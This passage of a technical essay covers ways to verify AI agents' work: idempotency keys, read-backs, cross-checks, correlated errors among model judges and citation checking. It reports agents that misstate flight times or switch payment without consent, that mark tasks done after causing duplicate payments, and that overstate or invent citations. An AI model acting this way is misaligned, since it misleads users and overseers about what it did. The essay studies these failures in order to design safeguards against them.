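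Waiting works if that limit is known and short. When every delayed request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before reading gave the right result in 99% of runs. But when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took almost 50 minutes. With the same delays but every service accepting keys, the agents were right in 92% of runs, and the average run took less than a minute.

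The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. Agents resent 432 delayed requests with the original key, and none produced a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 repeated requests produced a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both retries produced duplicates.

The harness should therefore create and store the key instead of leaving the choice to the model. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models used the valid key every time.

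The key must also stay the same across retries. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent, the action, its contents and a rounded time. If the harness recalculates this key for a later retry, the rounded time may have changed, and the bank would then treat the retry as a new payment. A key built from the supplier and invoice number avoids this. The bank must still have the key on record when the retry arrives. Liu and colleagues assume that the service keeps keys for 24 hours, after which a repeated request could count as new.

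Many services don't accept keys. Only two of the eleven operations in Li's simulation that needed a key accepted one, and Li suspects that real services do no better. Without a key, a request that the network delivers twice can cause two payments, even though the agent receives an ordinary success message. If the postcondition requires exactly one payment, reading the state can reveal the duplicate, though it can't prevent it. A second read at the end of the day would also find most requests that arrived late. The agent's report can't replace these reads, because agents marked the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had caused a duplicate.

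### Reading the right record

A read-back is only as reliable as the record it reads. Suppose the accounting program keeps its own copy of the payments and marks Keller's invoice "paid" as soon as it sends the request. A harness that reads this copy will find "paid" even if the bank rejected the payment, so the harness has to check the bank's own record.

An outdated copy causes the opposite error, making a completed action look as if it hasn't happened. Li looked at runs in which the reply was lost and the agent read the state before retrying. Of these runs, 0.8% ended with a duplicate when the records were up to date, compared with 13.4% when the records lagged. If the bank documents how long the lag lasts, the verifier can return "unknown" until that time has passed.

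A payment can also exist but have the wrong details. If the bank shows 148 euros instead of 1,480, the postcondition is false, and the procedure by Mansoor and colleagues would send the payment again. Retrying may be right for a half-filled table row, which a second attempt can complete, but here it would leave Keller with two payments. For payments, the verifier needs to return a separate result, "present but wrong", that stops the workflow.

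As with reconciliation totals, the verifier has to get the expected amount independently of the agent. Otherwise, an amount the agent misread will match the bank's record, and the check will miss the error.

### Actions that leave little to read

Some effects are hard to read back. After an agent sends an email, the Sent folder can show that the message left, but not that it arrived or that anyone read it. In Li's simulation, new messages took two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, so an agent could check it, find nothing and send the email again.

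Agents showed no sign of being more careful with actions they couldn't undo. After an ambiguous failure, they repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking whether the first attempt had worked in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference could be due to chance.

The harness can create its own record for such actions. Before sending an email, it stores the message with a unique identifier in an outbox, then marks the entry as sent when the mail server accepts it. If the program crashes before then, the unmarked entry means the outcome is unknown, and the harness can hold the email until someone checks. When the content is critical, the recipient should confirm it. AHRQ's *Tool*, a US health agency's guidance on repeating messages, warns that recipients may not read an email promptly.

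An agent can be safer with no way to read the state than with a poor one. One social network in Li's simulation offered no list of posts, so the agents usually asked a human operator when they couldn't tell whether a failed request had taken effect. They produced duplicates in 13% of those runs. When the agents could read back an action that had no key, they produced duplicates in 28% of runs with up-to-date records and 31% with delayed ones, because they trusted records that didn't yet show a request in progress. The simulated operator always knew what had happened, but a real one may not.

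### The right result by a forbidden route

Even a perfect reading of the final state can miss how the agent got there. Cao and colleagues call a run a "corrupt success" if it ends in the correct state but the agent breaks a rule or misinforms the user on the way. In one run, an agent changed a customer's flight exactly as the benchmark required but told the customer that the plane would leave at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. When the customer's chosen form of payment failed, the agent also switched to another without asking again.

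Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench. GPT-5 then judged each transcript using the policy and the task's correct solution. A success counted as clean only if the agent had followed the policy, respected the customer's wishes, answered every question, and correctly described the rules, the data and its own actions.

| Model | Domain | Successful runs | Clean successes, share of all runs | Corrupt share of successes |
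|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt and agreed with it on 124, so its precision was about 95%. That figure doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. In 50 of the 131 runs, the judge found that the agent's actions or decisions had broken the policy. It flagged many of the others only because the agent had said something false, such as misstating a baggage rule. These results suggest that a correct database is weak evidence that the agent followed the rules or told the customer the truth, but they don't show that most successes are unsafe.

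Suppose the accounts department requires a manager's approval for every payment above 1,000 euros. If the agent pays Keller's 1,480 euros without that approval, the bank's records still look correct. A gate could have stopped the payment, but a read-back can find the violation only if the workflow records the approval and the postcondition requires it to be timestamped before the payment.

The verifier should also read individual transactions, not just balances. If the agent pays Keller twice and recovers one payment, the balance is correct, but the list of transactions still shows all three transfers. To prevent wrong statements about a payment, the harness can write the confirmation itself, filling in the amount, date and reference from the bank's record, so that the finance manager doesn't have to rely on the model's account of the payment.

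## Cross-checks against independent sources

Reading the bank's records can confirm that Keller received 1,840 euros, but not that 1,840 was the right amount. To verify the amount, the workflow needs a cross-check, a comparison with a second source that doesn't depend on the agent.

Accountants have long used a cross-check called the three-way match. Before they pay an invoice, they compare it with the purchase order and the receiving report, a record of what arrived. Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* requires all three to agree before payment. Services such as repairs have no receiving report, so the university compares only the order and the invoice. Here is the match for Keller's invoice 4417, with the agent's ledger entry added.

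| Record | Who makes it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The buyer's purchasing staff | 37 lamps at 32 euros, 1,480 euros with VAT |
| Receiving report | The buyer's warehouse | 37 lamps |
| Invoice | Keller | 37 lamps, 1,480 euros |
| Ledger entry | The agent | 1,840 euros |

The ledger entry doesn't match the order, so the payment stops. If Keller had billed 37 lamps but delivered 30, the invoice would match the order, and only the receiving report would reveal the shortage. Matching these records does not catch a duplicate invoice unless the program also marks the order as billed.

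The match works because different people make the records. AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process* recommends separating these duties so that it takes more than one dishonest person to steal from the company. Separation also protects against honest mistakes. If one agent places the order, records the delivery and enters the invoice, a single misunderstanding can put the same wrong quantity in all three records. The check also fails if a warehouse worker copies "37" from the order without counting the lamps.

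### What independence means

For cross-checking, two sources are independent when an error in one does not make the same error more likely in the other. This adapts the definition from probability theory, where two events are independent if the occurrence of one doesn't change the probability of the other.

Comparing two sources misses an error only if both have the same wrong value. Two clerks who separately misread an amount will rarely write down the same wrong number, so comparing their entries usually exposes the problem. But a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two clerks who both get it wrong always agree.

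Whether two sources are independent depends on the error being checked for. An agent might find on two news websites that Keller has 480 employees, when both sites copied the number from a press release in which somebody had typed 480 instead of 840. Comparing the sites would catch a typing error by one of the journalists, but not the error in the press release. To check the press release, the agent needs a number that somebody collected separately.

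Asking the same model twice has a similar limit. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined repeated estimates of unknown quantities. A model's answers to one question scattered almost independently around their average, but the average was also off, and asking again reduces only the scatter. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that every model was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though it wasn't told where the answers came from.

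A second run of the same model can still help if it brings in something new. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as looking up a source for a specific claim. *When Tools Lie* (2026) distinguishes repeating a calculation from checking it by another method. In one example, a faulty tool gave 8 as the only solution of x² − 11x + 24 = 0. The agent factored the equation instead of calling the tool again, and found both solutions, 3 and 8. If the tool's error was consistent, a second call would have returned only 8 again.

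A database offers no independent evidence about anything the agent wrote to it. If the agent looks up Keller's invoice in the ledger a week later, it will find the 1,840 it entered itself. *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) tests agents in this position. An agent receives three earlier assistants' reports about a record it can't see, for instance on whether an order has left the warehouse. The researchers chose the true value at random, so if all three reports are wrong, the agent can't work it out by reasoning. A harness can keep an agent from checking its work against its own entries by storing who last wrote each field and leaving that agent's fields out of the cross-checks.

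The independence of two models from different companies is harder to judge. They have probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share its misconceptions, but how often they do has to be measured.

### The joint miss rate

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so 1% of errors pass both. If they miss the same errors, 10% pass both.

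Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the overlap with the phi coefficient, φ, which is the ordinary correlation applied to yes-or-no data. It is 0 for independent misses and 1 for identical ones. If the checks miss shares a and b of the errors, the definition of φ gives:

joint miss rate = ab + φ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

When both miss an equal share m, this becomes m² + φm(1 − m). The table shows the results for the month with 20 wrong invoice entries.

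| Correlation φ | Joint miss rate at m = 10% | Errors left, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 = 1% | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 = 10% | 2 |

If two checks each catch 90% of all errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second check catches only 45% of the errors that the first one missed. The correlation can also be slightly negative, as when one check misses only duplicates and the other misses only swapped digits, so that no error gets past both. It therefore makes sense to choose a second check that catches what the first one misses, even if another candidate has a higher overall detection rate.

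### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers relied on independence long before language models, in a method called N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

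Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

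Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

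The 1,255 cases can include inputs on which two programs gave different wrong outputs. A comparison would expose those errors, so the number hidden by agreement may be lower. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations based on independence overestimate the method's reliability, not that the method is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 test cases. At least two of them failed on the same input for 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the failures were independent. The most common mistake, which appeared in all three programming languages, was to compute the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

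Voting still helped, since single programs failed on 387 inputs on average and majority votes of three programs failed on 131. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that produced more than half of all failures. Without that program, single programs averaged about 173 failures.

### Shared errors among language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines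 AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of this, because the best models would all choose the correct answer and be marked wrong in the same way. Such mistakes don't seem to be the main cause, at least in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. An audit in that paper flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key, and removing those questions changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

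Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of independent votes. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, it is:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

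Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families, but the correlation between them was 0.39, so they were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. A panel can still be useful despite this overlap. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge set-ups were worth about 2.6 votes but outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt.

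Newer models still make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right about 92% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. Errors correlated at only 0.07 between strong judges and small open-weight judges, but the small ones were right just 66% of the time. The table applies the joint-miss formula to these rounded figures, assuming a strong judge makes 100 decisions and gets 8 wrong.

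| Second judge | Errors it exposes, of 8 | Disagreements to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Another strong judge | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| A small judge | 4.4 | 35 |

The small judge exposes more errors because it makes different mistakes. But the strong judge was right in about 30 of the 35 disagreements, so someone would have to do a lot of investigating to find one extra error.

### What a second opinion or new evidence adds

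Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The two models' misses still overlapped, with a correlation of about 0.3 by the formula above. About 70% of the findings in such reviews matched no planted error, though some may have been real errors already in the material.

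The gain may come more from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than from its being a different model. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found about 52% of the errors, and the difference from the mixed pair could be due to chance. Song compared equal numbers of reviews but had no token counts for most of them, so the number of tokens used per error found is unknown. Reviewer skill may also explain the results of *PROVE* (2026), which tested checks on answers to medical image questions. Checks by GPT-5.4 reached an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.726 when models checked their own answers. But GPT-5.4 reached 0.801 when checking its own answers, so most of that gap seems to reflect its skill as a checker.

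Giving an agent new data can matter far more than asking it for a second opinion. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, gave agents false tool results for 24 questions about public data tables, and all the first answers were wrong. When the second attempt had access to the correct data, all 48 answers were right. When it also got false data, none of the 48 was right. Telling the agent to review its first answer instead of starting again made almost no difference, with 47 right answers when it had the correct data and none when it got false data.

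In a larger test, only the first tool result was false. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 89% of 118 tasks with one run and on all of them with a fresh second run. The second run raised the average time from 17 to 36 seconds. When the second run was given the first answer to verify, automatic scoring put the success rate at 90%. That score was probably too low, because human readers who rescored 20 of the tasks found no difference between the two methods, so it may not mean that seeing the first answer misled the second run.

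*VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses fresh runs to check reference answers for finance and law tasks. One agent writes an analysis from selected evidence. A second agent receives the same evidence and a list of the required outputs, and works out the values without seeing the first agent's. A third compares the two analyses and traces every difference to its cause. This exposed a defect in 5.9% of the candidate finance tasks and 16.2% of the law tasks. The whole process, which includes several other checks, used a median of 24.4 million tokens per finished finance task.

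The third agent also goes back to the evidence when the two analyses agree, because both may rest on the same false premise. The method still can't detect evidence that was left out of the selection. In one banking task, the two analyses agreed, but a document outside the selection supported a second valid answer.

By comparison, a three-way match takes very little computation. If the orders and receiving reports are already in a database, a program can check each invoice with two lookups and no model.

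### When the sources disagree

A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which side is wrong. Suppose the agent enters 2% of amounts incorrectly, and suppliers' statements are wrong for 0.5% of invoices, independently of the agent. Of 1,000 invoices, about 20 will have a wrong entry and a correct statement, and about 5 will have a correct entry and a wrong statement. The agent's entry is therefore more likely to be the wrong one, but a program that always copied the statement into the ledger would introduce an error in one mismatch out of five.

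A majority settles a disagreement only if the sources are independent. If the order and the receiving report both give 37 lamps and the invoice gives 40, the supplier may have made a mistake. But the buyer may instead have added three lamps by telephone, and the warehouse may have copied its number from the order. Finding out which happened requires checking something earlier than all three records, such as the lamps themselves or the telephone note.

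Some systems respond to conflicting results without deciding on the spot which is correct. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected after a short delay and the crew used backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red if two programs gave different results. Similarly, when two sources give different values for an invoice, a workflow can hold the payment and keep both values, along with where each came from.

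The agent shouldn't resolve the mismatch by editing one of the values. Models tended to do this with contradictory documents in the balance-sheet tests by Tumpati and colleagues. Agents also often fail to correct errors they have found. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a command line. About 93% of the errors they reported in their own work were real, but they fixed only about half of the real ones.

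Some mismatches are not errors, because the two sources describe different things. For example, the invoice may list 37 lamps while the receiving report for March lists 20, because Keller delivers the other 17 in April. The program can handle such cases if somebody defines in advance what each field means, how much rounding is acceptable and how to add up partial deliveries. But a loose tolerance hides errors. If the program accepts any difference below 25%, it will miss the 360-euro difference between 1,480 and 1,840.

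## Provenance links and automated citation checking

A provenance link is a stored connection from a claim to the exact source passage or record it is based on. When an agent writes a report, a sentence may be based on one passage in a long document, and the link saves the reader from searching for that passage to check the sentence. Checking an invoice against a purchase order is easier because both amounts are database fields that a program can compare.

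Suppose the purchasing staff ask an agent for a report on the company's suppliers. The report states that "Keller delivered 94% of its orders on time in 2025" and cites Keller's annual report. That document has 60 pages, so few readers will look for the figure.

### What a link has to hold

Rasheed and colleagues propose storing a report's evidence as a graph that connects sources, reasoning steps and claims. For the claim about Keller, the graph could hold the following.

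| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Keller delivered 94% of its orders on time in 2025", and its place in the report |
| Source | The address of Keller's annual report, and the time when the agent read it |
| Passage | "In the second half of 2025, 94% of our lamp orders left the warehouse on time." |
| Steps in between | None, because the agent took the figure directly from the passage |
| Relation | The passage supports the claim |

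The steps matter when a claim combines several passages. If the report says that late lamp shipments fell by two thirds, the link needs both half-year figures, 18% and 6%, and the calculation (18 − 6) / 18, so that a program can repeat it. The relation can also be "contradicts", so the graph can store evidence against a claim.

The link should contain a copy of the passage because web pages change and disappear. A Pew Research Center study found that 25% of the web pages that existed at some point between 2013 and 2023 were no longer available. Recording the source also guards against mislabelled material, such as the error messages that led to the invented "platform crisis" in Wu's system.

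An ordinary log of tool calls can't replace a provenance link, because it records that the agent opened Keller's annual report but not which sentence supports the claim.

### Five levels of checking

The table lists five questions about a cited claim and applies them to the sentence about Keller.

| Level | Question | Who can answer it | Claim about Keller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the address lead to a page? | Code | Yes |
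| 2 | Is the page on the topic? | Usually a model | Yes |
| 3 | Does the passage support the claim? | A model or a person | No. It covers only lamps, half a year and departures from the warehouse |
| 4 | Is the quotation on the page, and does it contain the claim's number? | Code | Yes |
| 5 | Does the report include the evidence against the claim? | A model with a person | No. The next page gives 81% for deliveries of all products in 2025 |

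A workflow that relied only on code would accept this claim, because the claim passes the checks at levels 1 and 4. Those two checks cost almost nothing, so it makes sense to run them before paying for a model to check level 3. This version passes every level: "Keller reports that 81% of its 2025 deliveries were on time."

Even that sentence may be wrong, because the figure comes from Keller. The buyer's receiving reports would be an independent source.

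Whether a claim is supported is therefore a separate question from whether it is true. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, first checks whether the agent's tool results contain evidence for a claim, and then whether the claim is correct. It counts a claim as hallucinated only if the tool results contain no evidence for it and another source refutes it.

### Addresses that never existed

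In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the web addresses that ten models and agents cited. They sent a request to each address and, if it failed, looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a dead address as hallucinated if the archive had no copy.

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited addresses were dead, and 3% to 13% probably never existed. The rates were highest for a deep research agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep research agents run many searches and write a long report. OpenAI's deep research agent invented only 3.5% of its addresses. Most of its dead links led to pages that had once existed, which suggests it had found them in an outdated search index.

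Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented addresses lower bounds, but the estimates could also be too high because the archive is incomplete. A real page that the archive never copied counts as invented once it goes offline.

Three models then used urlhealth, an 83-line checking tool, to correct their own citations. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

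Those final figures count only confirmed dead links. The tool couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because of paywalls and websites that block automated requests. When the researchers opened 600 such addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that share holds for all three models, the true rate of dead links was about 1% to 3%.

A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were not live. The harness can remove dead links itself. It can also reject any address that doesn't appear in the agent's tool results, and this check is exact and needs no web request.

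References to books and papers need a different check, because many have no web address. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) compared fields in these references, such as the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), with the correct records. Plain text matching was enough to check 94.1% of the fields, and a model judged the rest.

A suspicious reference may still be real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in the computing education literature, and human reviewers confirmed 30 as fabricated. The reviewers were deliberately cautious, so the actual number may be higher.

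### Working links and unsupported claims

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the next two levels on reports by 14 models. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence.

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic. The pages supported the claims much less often, from 39% of cited claims for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly every link from GPT-5.4 worked, but only 48% of its claims were supported.

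The researchers also varied how many tool calls two models could make before writing. The table shows the share of claims that the cited page supported.

| Maximum number of tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% at every depth, so a check that stopped at level 2 would have missed the decline. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. That is plausible, but an agent that searches more may also make more claims, or more specific ones, and the experiment didn't control for this.

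The method probably understates support. It counts a claim as unsupported if the judge's verdict is uncertain. When one citation follows several sentences, the program applies it to all of them, even if it belongs only to the last. The topic check read only the first 5,000 characters of a page, about 800 words. If the support check had the same limit, it would have missed any evidence further down. The researchers adjusted the support judge after reading 50 to 100 of its decisions, but don't report its error rate.

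### Quotations and numbers

An agent can make checking easier by quoting the passage it relies on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 questions from medical guidelines and give a word-for-word quotation for every claim. Code looked for each quotation in the guideline, allowing for small differences such as capitalization. A model then judged whether the quotations alone supported the whole claim. For claims with only partial support, this judging model also searched the rest of the text that the answering model had read.

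| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Fully supported by the quotation | Fully supported after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5 almost never misquoted the guidelines, but its quotations usually supported only part of the claim. In one answer, it recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy and gave a quotation that confirmed the dose but didn't mention the week.

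The last column suggests that most of these claims had a basis in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little to show it. That is a much smaller fault than inventing a recommendation, but a doctor who reads only the quotation can't tell which has happened. When the researchers asked for quotations that covered every point, support improved for most models, though a gap remained.

Code can detect some of these gaps by extracting the numbers from a claim and searching the quotation for each one. In the aspirin example, it would find 81 but not 12. The code needs rules to match equivalent notations, such as "half" and "50%". A matching number proves little by itself, as the 94% for Keller's lamps shows.

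### Evidence that a report leaves out

A claim can have a supporting passage and still mislead if the same sources contain evidence against it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) defines smoothing as drawing conclusions that are stronger or broader than the cited documents justify. For each main conclusion in a report, one agent collected supporting passages from all the cited documents, and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judge model compared the conclusion with both collections and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

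They tested seven systems on four sets of questions. In every combination, at least 22% of the conclusions scored 3 or higher, which means the smoothing was material. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85% to 93%. These shares may be too high, since a human reader agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more in a sample. People also find the boundary hard to judge. Two readers gave the same score to 58% of the claims, though they were within one point of each other on 96%.

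Part of the cause is that agents cite pages they haven't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short search engine extracts, which often leave out a study's limitations.

The researchers then gave both models the full text of the cited documents and told them to match the strength of each claim to its evidence.

| Conclusions with material smoothing | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
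|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 29% | 61% |
| With instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| With full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| With both | 12% | 25% |

A harness can enforce part of this remedy by rejecting citations to any page the agent hasn't opened. The log of tool calls is enough for this check.

Checking every claim against every document for contrary evidence takes a lot of computation. A report with 50 claims and 40 sources needs 2,000 comparisons. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle conflicting evidence, reports that giving the checker all documents at once is faster but often less accurate, because models overlook contradictions in long texts. Neither approach finds evidence in documents that the agent never retrieved.

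### How often automatic checkers are wrong

Levels 2, 3 and 5 usually depend on a model's judgement, so the checker's own errors matter. Researchers often measure how well the checker agrees with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the test with medical quotations, the checker's kappa against two human readers was 0.86 and 0.81, about the same as the 0.85 between the readers. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) found a kappa of 0.82 for citations in Chinese legal reports.

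The checker and human readers agree less when the checker has to name the fault. In *GANDR* (2026), which also concerns legal answers, legally trained readers questioned 80% of the claims that the checker flagged, and the checker flagged 87.5% of the claims they questioned. But when it had to choose among four verdicts, such as "partially supported" or "wrong source", its kappa was only 0.28. Its flags are a good reason to look at a claim, but its explanations are much less reliable. If the program that splits the text into claims drops one, the checker can't flag it.

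False alarms can be very common. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited 606 cases in which a checker had rejected a claim. The claim was wrong in 284 of them, so the checker's precision was 47%. The checker was wrong in 235 cases, and in 37 the claim followed a different version of the guideline. Storing the guideline's version number would help resolve those 37.

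Claims in research reports are harder to check because the evidence may be spread over several papers. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro et al., 2026) tested checkers on 621 such claims. Older tools that match a claim with short search results were right 52% to 59% of the time. The paper's own agent, which reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them, was right 83% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 87% with GPT-5.

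Based on the published precision and recall, the GPT-5 version flagged roughly 80% of the unsupported claims and 8% of the supported ones. Excluding errors the researchers had planted, about 27% of the claims were unsupported. In a report with 100 claims and that error rate, the checker would flag about 22 of the 27 unsupported claims and 6 of the 73 supported ones, leaving 5 silent errors.

The GPT-4.1 version cost $1.16 per claim, or $116 for a report with 100 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to 21 cents per claim and the accuracy to 76%.

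These accuracy figures may favour the new checker, because experts had revised the benchmark's answers after reading the checker's arguments. The original answers weren't reliable either. Working alone, specialists with PhD-level training correctly judged only 60.8% of a hidden set of test claims in their own fields. After three rounds of reviewing automatic checkers' verdicts and evidence, they reached 90.9%. Some of that gain may come from seeing the same claims again, but it suggests that people check claims much better with evidence at hand.

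A checker also depends on the information in its input. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an assistant claimed that an archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. The tool's output included a line showing that these were only the first 20 of 4,772, and all three checkers rejected the claim. Without that line, the list would have looked complete.

### Where the link breaks

Some research systems divide the work among several agents. One searches and summarises pages, another writes notes, and a main agent, the orchestrator, assembles the report. A citation can get lost at each handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors in three open-source systems. They started from a faulty sentence in the final report and worked backwards, comparing each agent's output with its input until they found a mismatch.

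In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were attributed to the orchestrator. About 31% of all the errors were statements that the agent's input didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The orchestrator made mistakes in only 31% of its sampled sentences, compared with 71% for the agent that wrote the notes, but many of the errors in the notes never reached the report.

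If the note-writing agent leaves out a citation and the orchestrator repeats the uncited statement, the tracing rule counts this as the orchestrator's error, because the orchestrator should have used only cited material. A developer could fix the fault in either agent. The method's verdicts matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences.

Agents were most reliable when they worked on one document at a time. Only 3.8% of the extracts that AI-Q took from single pages had lost necessary context. When the orchestrator was given these extracts instead of the notes, the share of sentences with full citation support rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect. With 50 reports and standard errors of 3 to 4 points, either gain could be due to chance, but both changes are easy to make.

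### Measures for a whole report

Rasheed and colleagues propose four measures of how easy a report is to audit. In this example, the supplier report has 40 claims and 50 citations, each linking one claim to one source.

| Measure | Definition | Supplier report |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path to a source / all claims | 36 of 40 = 90% |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim / all citations | 35 of 50 = 70% |
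| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions / all such conflicts | 1 of 4 = 25% |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim | 20 minutes for 10 claims = 2 minutes |

Code can calculate coverage, but an agent can raise it by attaching more links. Measuring soundness guards against that, but the result is affected by the support checker's errors. Suppose 95% of a report's citations are sound, and the checker has the error rates estimated above for the GPT-5 version of DeepFact. It would pass 92% of the sound citations and 20% of the others, so the measured soundness would be 0.95 × 0.92 + 0.05 × 0.20, or about 88%.

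Contradiction transparency is the hardest of the four to measure, because someone has to find all the conflicts first. Measuring audit effort requires timing experts as they verify claims. Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources behind each claim as an easier substitute, but one long, technical passage can take longer to verify than five simple ones.

None of these measures covers the source's reliability. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found no benchmark that audits the whole chain, from the claim and its citation to the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

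### Credit for links that prove nothing

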